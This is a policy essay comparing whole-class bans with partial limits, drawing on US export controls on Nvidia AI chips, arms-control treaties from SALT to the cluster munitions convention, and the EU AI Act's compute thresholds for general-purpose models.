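Nvidia's first redesign, the H800, kept all of the H100's processing power, but the second, the H20, had about 15 per cent of it. The density test meant that Nvidia could avoid the controls only by selling its customers a much weaker chip, which is what a class-wide rule is supposed to achieve.

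But the H20 was a better chip than its score suggests. It could read its memory at 4,000 gigabytes a second, faster than the H100's 3,350, and neither TPP nor density counts memory. Training a model depends mostly on calculation, but running one depends heavily on how fast the chip can fetch data. As companies began using more of their computing power to run models, TPP and density became worse measures of a chip's usefulness. In December 2024 the government restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes this as part of an effort to delay China's AI and chip industries. The restriction applied only to memory sold separately, so Nvidia could go on selling the H20 with its memory attached.

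For most of the 30 months from October 2022 to April 2025, Nvidia sold AI chips in China that it had designed to fall just below the export limits in force at the time.

Unlike the limits of the 1990s, the 4,800 line has not risen, and this was deliberate. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that the United States would give up the "sliding scale" of staying a couple of generations ahead and would seek as large a lead as possible. In its 2023 replies to public comments, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls within the Commerce Department, promised regular reviews and accepted that its parameters might need re-evaluating. It said it had given so little notice because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

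The line also covers a gaming card from 2022, the RTX 4090, which scores about 5,300. Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China that scores about 4,700. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company was complaining of "outdated" controls in October 2026. The complaint is fair for gamers, but a line that looks more outdated each year serves the aims of a government trying to widen a lead.

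### Reversals in Washington and Beijing

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world. It exempted certain allies and small orders. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

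In April 2025, the new administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 after all, and the company wrote off about $4.5 billion in inventory and commitments. The government changed its mind in July, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July.

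In December 2025, eight months after stopping the H20, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times its TPP. The government would take a 25 per cent cut. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, and the MI325X, made by Nvidia's rival AMD, has one of about 20,900. BIS set the new limits to fit these two existing chips, whereas Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit a limit already in place.

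The January rule also caps exports of a product to China at half of what its maker has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment, and buyers have to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. These conditions are sensible in principle, but they depend on knowing who the buyer is. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* recounts a New York Times investigation of one approved buyer, New Matrix, whose listed address was an empty building. Corporate records tied the company's owners to an investment firm under US restrictions.

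Few H200s reached China at first, largely because Beijing held them up. A US official told Congress in July 2026 that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. The buyers had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter to 25 October. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* adds that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

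Chinese companies also turned to the next chip below the threshold. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards, which Nvidia designed for workstations, at about $11,400 each, mainly to run models. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* quotes a source who expected Nvidia to supply only 5 to 10 per cent of what customers had requested.

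### Smuggled and rented chips

Buyers who cannot get a chip below the limit can try to get one above it illegally. Sen reports in *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens* that by late October 2026, servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy, were selling there for more than 20 million yuan, or about $3 million. NDTV Profit's *Banned From Top AI Chips, Chinese Giants Just Dropped $35 Billion* mentions that a contractor has pleaded guilty in a case involving the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of AI chips.

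The US government also suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the treasury secretary later accused the department of acting too slowly.

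Renting chips abroad was easier than smuggling them and, for years, apparently legal. Export law covers goods, software and technology, and BIS had advised that selling computing time was none of these, because only the results cross the border. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there rented them to Chinese customers. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

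Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that triggered reporting under President Biden's order on AI.

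The new limit counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot divide its chips among several connected buildings to stay below it. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of twenty unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could easily run models for customers. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. This may be ordinary compliance or the start of another redesign to get around the limit.

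BIS also added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments. If a data centre will not say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knows a licence is required. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that computing for "commercial recommender" systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, is exempt. The same chips can train a recommender or a language model, so the exemption depends on what the customer uses them for, and somebody will have to check. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

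The legal basis for restricting remote access to AI chips is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. BIS now maintains that renting these chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Companies that relied on its earlier advice have good reason to object.

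### Have the chip controls worked?

The evidence that export controls have limited China's supply of AI chips comes mainly from production. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gaps puts the total computing power of Huawei's output at roughly 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's total.

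The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes that the controls should stay. It calculates that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Prices also suggest a shortage. A server with eight H200s cost about 6 million yuan in China in late October, three times as much as a year earlier, though Beijing's own limits on imports must explain some of the increase.

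A Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese firms had largely overcome the controls, but he had an obvious interest in saying so, and Epoch's figures are hard to reconcile with the claim. A better argument against the controls is that they gave Huawei a protected market. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that they had cut Nvidia's share of China's market for AI data-centre chips from nearly all to practically nothing. Chinese firms that would have bought American chips now pay for the development of Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Chinese hardware was catching up on paper, but that its software was unreliable and poorly documented. Developers are likely to fix such software sooner if they can't buy Nvidia's chips instead.

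Critics can also point to what Chinese companies have achieved. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which impressed American researchers in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, the chips Nvidia designed to comply with the first rule. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had found that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. If he is right, they smuggled or rented chips that no licence allowed them to buy. But a few leading laboratories need far fewer chips than a whole economy, so China could have competitive models and still be severely short of computing power.

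The limits on finished chips have been the weakest part of the system. Nvidia twice designed chips to fall outside them, and smugglers and companies renting out chips later got around them. The controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment have held up better and account for most of the gap in Epoch's estimates. They are more like nuclear safeguards than the chip limits are, because a handful of companies in friendly countries make nearly all of the advanced equipment and memory, and a Chinese factory cannot rent either over the internet. Their weakness is that China can learn to make both, and Epoch expects China's supply of memory to grow quickly by 2028.

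## Whole-class bans and partial limits in weapons treaties

The United States could tighten its chip limits after Nvidia designed products around them, because it had written the limits alone. Rival governments that sign a treaty can rarely tighten it later, since the country that found the gap would have to agree to close it. They have to decide at the start whether to ban a whole class of weapon or to limit only its number, design or use. They give up less under a partial limit, but after the 1922 naval treaty limited battleships, the signatories competed in cruisers instead.

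### Missiles

In 1972, as part of a package called SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, meaning silos on land and tubes in submarines. The freeze did not address the number of warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. This mattered because American engineers had just developed missiles that could carry several warheads and send each to a different target. According to *SALT Treaties*, they were five years ahead of their Soviet rivals.

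The Americans had 1,054 land-based missiles and 656 on submarines, by the count in FAS's *SALT 1*, published by the Federation of American Scientists. That makes 1,710 launchers. During the 1970s they put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles. Counting one apiece for the other 664, the total is

550 × 3 + 496 × 10 + 664 = 7,274,

or more than four warheads for every launcher. The Soviet Union followed from the mid-1970s, and its largest missile, the SS-18, carried up to ten.

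SALT I negotiators counted launchers because satellites could photograph silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. The United States was also reluctant to give up its lead in multiple-warhead missiles. Both countries broadly kept to the freeze on launchers, so SALT I succeeded in terms of compliance. But limiting launchers increased the incentive to load more warheads onto each one.

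The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from having a whole class of weapons, ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The main target was the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads that could hit most of Western Europe. During the talks, negotiators widened the ban to block substitutes. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988) explains that the United States wanted limits on missiles with ranges below 1,000 kilometres because they could do many of the same jobs as longer-range ones. The United States also insisted that the ban apply worldwide, since the Soviet Union could otherwise have driven missiles from Asia back to Europe.

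The ban covered missiles with conventional as well as nuclear warheads. Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official, called its effect on conventional cruise missiles "the single most serious defect" in the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Perle Backs Non-Nuclear Cruise Missiles*. The ban was broader than the treaty's nuclear purpose required, but exempting conventional missiles would have required inspectors to determine what was inside each warhead. Under the full ban, they only had to identify the missile.

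A total ban made verification easier in another way. At a summit in October 1986, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered to keep 33 SS-20 missiles in Asia. To prove a violation of that limit, the United States would have had to find 34 of them there at about the same time. Under a total ban, a single missile is a violation, as the Los Angeles Times' *Cheating on Arms Treaty Not Worth It, Experts Say* pointed out.

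The treaty still needed elaborate checks. The first stage of the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the Soviet Union could keep, looked like the first stage of the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore watched the gates of the Votkinsk factory that had assembled both, and up to six times a year the Soviets had to open the roofs of SS-25 garages so that satellites could see inside. Under the treaty text published by FAS, if one missile has a banned range, every missile of that type counts as banned, so a country could not keep some by saying it had modified them to fly less far.

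The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Former CIA director William Colby conceded that the Soviets might hide a few, but told senators that "it is not possible to hide an effective military force" (Los Angeles Times, 1988). He was probably right about a force large enough to change the military balance. The Soviets could give up the SS-20 without losing much, because their longer-range missiles could reach the same cities.

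### How the INF Treaty ended

The INF Treaty did not ban missiles on ships and aircraft, and it let both countries test them from fixed launchers on land. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports the American account of how Russia used this exemption to develop a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. By that account, Russia first fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which was legal for a naval weapon, and then fired it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test looked permissible, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

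The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and formally accused it of a violation in 2014. Russia replied that the missile could fly no more than 480 kilometres. In October 2018 President Trump announced that he would leave the treaty, citing Russia's violation and China's missiles, which the treaty did not cover. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers the missile's canister, but American officials stayed away, saying that nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at it. By then Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a formerly banned range 16 days later, and in November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine.

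On-site inspections ended in May 2001, and Russia began developing the 9M729 a few years later. Even if inspections had continued, inspectors might not have found the missile, since they could visit only the sites listed in the treaty. American intelligence agencies noticed the tests anyway. Responding was harder, because the United States could not prove its case in public without exposing its sources and could not make Russia destroy the missile.

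### Landmines

Governments have tried both partial limits and a whole-class ban on landmines. A 1980 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, restricted where armies could lay mines. Armies could not lay mines in towns unless a military target was nearby or they marked the minefield. If they scattered mines from aircraft or artillery, they had to record the location or use mines that would stop working. Many armies ignored the rules, and some laid mines to hurt civilians. By the mid-1990s, mines had killed thousands of civilians.

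In 1996 the members tightened the protocol by regulating the mines themselves. Every anti-personnel mine had to be detectable with a metal detector. Outside fenced and guarded minefields, at least 90 per cent had to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand was allowed to still work after 120 days. Governments could take up to nine years to comply with parts of these rules. Someone who found a mine in a field could not easily tell whether it was illegal, because that might depend on its electronics or on whether a fence had once stood around it.

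Campaigners and a group of sympathetic governments gave up on this approach and negotiated a separate treaty. In 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Convention, which bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. It has no inspectorate, but members must report on the destruction of their stocks, and holding any of these mines is a violation, except for a few kept for training. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reports that governments have removed or destroyed more than 53 million anti-personnel mines since the signing.

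The treaty bans only the class of mines designed to explode because of "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A mine that a soldier sets off by remote control is therefore legal, and so is an anti-vehicle mine, even with a device that kills anyone who tampers with it. The treaty's bigger limit is its membership. China, Russia and the United States never joined, and few of the countries that most wanted the weapon accepted the ban.

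### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters smaller bombs, called bomblets, over a wide area. Some bomblets fail to explode and later kill people who pick them up or step on them. During the 1999 Kosovo war, American and British aircraft reportedly dropped 2,000 cluster bombs containing 380,000 bomblets. At the specified failure rate of 5 per cent, about 19,000 bomblets would have been left live on the ground.

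The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which 94 countries signed in 2008, bans these weapons "under any circumstances". Its definition is more forgiving. It covers weapons that release explosive bomblets weighing less than 20 kilograms each, but it leaves out any weapon that meets all of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten bomblets.
- Each bomblet weighs more than 4 kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and attack a single target.
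- Each has an electronic device to destroy itself.
- Each also has an electronic feature that shuts it down.

Australia made sure the treaty's definition would exclude its German-designed SMArt 155 shells, each of which releases two anti-tank bomblets. If 5 per cent of the bomblets failed, ten shells would leave one dud on average. The exemption therefore fits the treaty's purpose fairly well, even though Australia asked for it to protect a weapon it owned.

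Some governments had wanted to exempt any bomblet that could destroy itself, but the record of the M85, an Israeli bomblet with a self-destruct device, undermined their case. Its makers claimed that about 1 per cent failed. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, clearance experts put the rate nearer 10 per cent. The negotiators avoided relying on any one safety feature, or on a failure rate measured at a test range. Inspectors can count and weigh bomblets without relying on the manufacturer's claims.

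The ban on cluster munitions has worked well among its members, which had destroyed all their declared stocks by the end of 2023. It has done less to restrain countries that haven't joined. Russia has used cluster munitions throughout its invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine has used them too, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in July 2023.

### Leaving the bans

In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. It had never owned cluster munitions, but its government wanted every available means of defence and pointed out that Russia used them. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the Ottawa Convention on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

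In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states had jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They argued that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown, and that their forces needed more freedom to choose their weapons. Finland's government, which shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, also said it had to prepare for a worse security environment. All five countries promised to keep protecting civilians. Norway also borders Russia, but decided in 2025 to stay in the treaty.

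Ukraine had also joined, but could not leave in the same way. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, unless the country is then in an armed conflict, in which case it takes effect when the conflict ends. In July 2025 Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the treaty has no procedure for suspension.

The five states that left had joined when a land war with Russia seemed unlikely, so they gave up little by complying. They left openly after giving notice, which is better than cheating. They might have stayed in a less absolute treaty. The 1996 rules, which still bind them, allow them to lay mines in fenced fields or use mines that soon stop working. But campaigners had sought a total ban because armies so often broke similar rules from 1980.

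### Nuclear weapons in orbit

A weapon should be easier to ban before anyone has it, because no army has to give it up. But the drafters have to guess what form it will take. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, governments promised not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". Long-range missiles pass through space without going into orbit, so the ban did not affect them.

The Soviet Union was already testing a weapon in between, the fractional orbital bombardment system. It would launch a warhead onto an orbital path, then slow it so that it fell on its target before completing a full circle. The warhead could reach the United States from the south, while American radars faced north. In November 1967, less than a month after the treaty took effect, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara revealed the system. He said it did not violate the treaty, because it would not complete an orbit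 and the tests had carried no nuclear warheads.

McNamara's reading was generous, since an object on an orbital path is arguably in orbit until something slows it down. But the United States had little reason to object to a weapon that was less accurate than an ordinary missile and carried a smaller warhead. The Soviet Union deployed 18 of them from 1969. The SALT II agreement of 1979 closed the gap by banning fractional orbital missiles by name. It never formally took effect, but the Soviets had retired theirs by 1983.

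No country is known to have kept a nuclear weapon in orbit, but missiles on the ground or in submarines are cheaper and easier to maintain and control. The ban may soon face a harder test, because in 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Placing one in orbit would clearly violate the treaty, but the treaty gives no one the right to inspect a satellite before launch. Russia denied the plan, and in April 2024 it vetoed a UN resolution that restated the ban.

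### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several armies could have built lasers to blind enemy soldiers, and in 1995 a Chinese company was offering one for sale. That October, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned any laser weapon designed to blind people permanently, even if it has other uses in combat. Under the "sole object" wording of the 1899 gas declaration, by contrast, adding a second use could make a weapon legal.

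In other respects the banned class is very small. Armies may use lasers to dazzle people temporarily, measure distances, guide bombs or disable optical equipment, even if they sometimes blind somebody by accident. In 2006, for example, American troops in Iraq used dazzlers on drivers who ignored warnings at checkpoints. The ban covers only harm to the naked eye or to someone wearing ordinary glasses, so it does not cover a laser designed to blind a soldier through binoculars.

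These exclusions made agreement possible, because armies could keep nearly everything they wanted from lasers. No army is known to have fielded a laser weapon that the protocol bans. Campaigners have since cited the protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human input. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, the law professor Crootof (2015) thinks it is a weak precedent, because an army that gives up permanent blinding can still stop a soldier with a dazzler, whereas some autonomous weapons do jobs that nothing else can.

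### Mirror-image bacteria

The newest proposal of this kind concerns mirror-image bacteria rather than a weapon. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror-image bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, because immune defences recognise molecules by their shape. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would mostly be unable to attack them either. Some of the scientists had worked towards creating mirror-image cells themselves, and the group thought success was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try to create mirror-image bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for such work, unless new evidence showed that it was safe.

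In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on mirror-image life. There is still no treaty on it, and restraint depends mainly on scientists and their funders. The Biological Weapons Convention would cover a mirror-image bacterium made as a weapon, but not one made for peaceful research, which could be just as dangerous if it escaped.

Mirror-image molecules are much less worrying than mirror-image cells. Some may make good drugs, because the body's enzymes break them down slowly, and chemists can produce them without any living organism. Researchers disagree about how far short of a cell this work should stop. A mirror-image ribosome, which assembles proteins, would make such drugs easier to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror-image bacterium. A ban on the cell alone would be easier to accept, but could leave lawful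 research only a short step from creating one.

### Autonomous weapons

Governments discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years, under the same convention that banned blinding lasers, before agreeing to write any rules. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they gave a group of experts two years to draft an international instrument. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the text uses a softer word than "negotiate" because some delegations objected to that term.

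Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the plan. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* quotes a campaigner who called the outcome "pushing the can down the road". That seems a little harsh, since the experts now have to produce a text, although the mandate does not commit anyone to banning any weapon.

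The experts first have to define autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a fairly broad definition, which the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* explains with the example of an armed drone. The drone counts as autonomous if, after a person switches it on, it selects and attacks a target itself, so that the person may not know who will be hit or when. It does not count if it flies itself to an area but an operator picks the target and orders the shot.

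The Red Cross wants to prohibit only two kinds of weapon that fit this description, those whose effects nobody can predict and those that target people directly. For the rest, it would limit the kinds of target, the area and the length of time the weapon is active, and require a way to switch it off. Before the conference, seven countries including Austria, Brazil and Mexico had likewise proposed banning some categories and restricting others.

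Crootof's definition is close to the Red Cross's, and she argues that many autonomous weapons already exist, such as sea mines that fire torpedoes on their own and missiles that find their own targets after launch. If a treaty defines autonomy broadly, it will cover weapons that armies rely on, and their governments will refuse to join. A treaty limited to weapons with humanlike reasoning will cover none that exist today. A machine that could reason that well might also be able to make the judgements that campaigners fear machines can't make.

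Limits on autonomous weapons are harder to verify than limits on missiles, because the difference between a legal weapon and an illegal one may be a few lines of software. Outsiders could not agree on whether a South Korean sentry gun, the SGR-A1, needed a human to approve each shot. Scharre and Lamberth add that a government could pass an inspection and then update the software on thousands of weapons. They suggest banning a visible class of weapon instead, such as all small armed drones, autonomous or not. The INF Treaty similarly banned conventional missiles along with nuclear ones. But small armed drones have become so important in Ukraine that few armies would now give them up.

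### What comparative studies have found

Crootof compared past attempts to ban weapons, from crossbows to cluster munitions, and found eight traits that make success more likely. A ban has better prospects if the weapon causes needless suffering, strikes indiscriminately, is not very effective, or does a job that armies can do another way. It also helps if the ban is clear and narrow, similar weapons are already regulated, the public pushes for it, and enough countries commit to it, especially those that make or use the weapon. In 2015 she thought only public pressure favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Diplomatic support has grown greatly since then, but mostly among countries that are not leading developers of these weapons.

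Scharre and Lamberth, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, studied a similar set of cases. They ask how much governments want a limit, given a weapon's military value and how horrible it seems, and whether the limit is practical. They find that complete bans usually hold better than rules about when a military may use a weapon. Between the world wars, for example, governments agreed that submarines should not sink merchant ships without first getting the crews to safety. A submarine that surfaced to do this became an easy target, and the rule collapsed in the Second World War.

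Scharre and Lamberth also find that legal status matters little. Governments have broken binding treaties and kept informal promises. In wartime, they hold back mostly because they fear the enemy will reply in kind. For this restraint to work, they need some way to see what the other side is doing, but not necessarily inspectors. Complicated limits can last in peacetime when only two countries have to agree, and Scharre and Lamberth give SALT I as an example. The example is fair if success means both countries kept their promises, but less so if it means the treaty slowed the build-up of warheads.

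Whether a treaty is a complete ban or a partial limit also depends on how one describes the class of weapons. The INF Treaty was a complete ban on one kind of missile and a partial limit on nuclear missiles in general. The cluster munitions treaty reads like a complete ban only because its exceptions are written into the definition of a cluster munition. Scharre and Lamberth consider this clever drafting because "no cluster munitions" carries a stigma that "some cluster munitions" would not. A ban's breadth may therefore matter less than whether its boundary falls where people already see a difference, as Schelling argued about gas.

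A more serious difficulty is that governments choose which weapons to ban, and they tend to choose those they can do without. Suppose that any rule on a weapon of little value has a 90 per cent chance of holding, and any rule on a valuable weapon a 30 per cent chance, whether it is a complete ban or a partial limit. Suppose also that governments mostly save complete bans for weapons of little value:

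| | Rules on weapons of little value | Rules on valuable weapons | Expected to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 complete bans | 16 | 4 | 15.6 (78%) |
| 20 partial limits | 4 | 16 | 8.4 (42%) |

Complete bans appear to work nearly twice as well as partial limits, even though a ban's breadth is assumed to have no effect. Both studies recognise that military value matters a great deal, but there are too few cases to separate its effect from that of breadth. The blinding laser protocol and the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit are particularly weak evidence, because armies had good alternatives to both weapons.

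The INF Treaty is better evidence, because it removed missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union had built at great expense and thought important. It held for about two decades, with inspectors present for the first 13 years. Landmines have been subject to both a complete ban and rules on use, and the ban clearly did more. But the countries that joined the ban were those most willing to give up mines, and several changed their minds when they felt threatened.

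## General-purpose AI: from regulating uses to regulating models

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an EU AI Act that regulated particular uses of AI. The final Act, in force since August 2024, kept those rules and added duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. Governments had made a similar move with landmines, first restricting where armies could lay them and later regulating the mines themselves.

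### A list of uses

The Act bans a few practices outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, manipulating people in ways that seriously harm them, and using AI to read employees' emotions at work. A longer list of "high-risk" uses covers eight areas, including policing, border control, education, hiring and access to credit. Euronews (2025) cites analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications as examples. Companies that supply such systems must manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The Commission can add new uses within the eight areas, but it cannot add a ninth area by itself.

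This approach suits software that does one job. Under the 2021 proposal, a system's risk category depended mainly on the intended purpose its maker stated. A large language model has no particular purpose. Its developer could truthfully say it was not meant for hiring. A company that used it to sort CVs would then be responsible for a model it had not built and could not inspect.

EU governments noticed the problem early. On 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they agreed on a draft with a section on general-purpose AI. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for the underlying models with codes of conduct, but a month later the negotiators settled on two tiers of binding rules.

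The lower tier covers every general-purpose model. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though free open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation. The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk". Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks that their providers must address. These providers must also test their models, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can fine a provider in either tier up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

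### Drawing the lines

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Developers needed something easier to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The definition takes precedence over this rule, so a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. An unusually versatile model still qualifies if it was trained with less compute than the threshold.

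A model belongs in the Act's upper tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence and comply while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the tier depends on what the model can do. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, based on criteria such as test results and the number of users.

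Anyone who knows a model's size can estimate its training compute. For a standard language model,

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore uses

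6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

just under the EU line. With 17 trillion tokens it would use 1.02 × 10²⁵ and fall into the upper tier, although the extra text would make little difference to its abilities. The guidelines also accept estimates within 30 per cent of the truth. A company that reported 9 × 10²⁴ in good faith might really have used up to 1.17 × 10²⁵, so regulators cannot reliably separate these two models.

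Developers can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For example, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed would cross the threshold in about 29 days. Companies plan such runs well ahead, so they can estimate compute before training, when few other measures of a model are available. They must therefore notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training has not begun.

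### Why compute is losing its link with capability

Training compute was a reasonable guide to capability when developers improved their models mostly by making them bigger. Some well-known models show how loose the connection has become:

| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
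| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are outside estimates by Epoch AI. DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 on most of the tests that DeepSeek published, with less than a tenth of the training compute. It needed less compute partly because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. So Llama 3.1 was above the EU threshold, but the stronger DeepSeek-V3 was below it.

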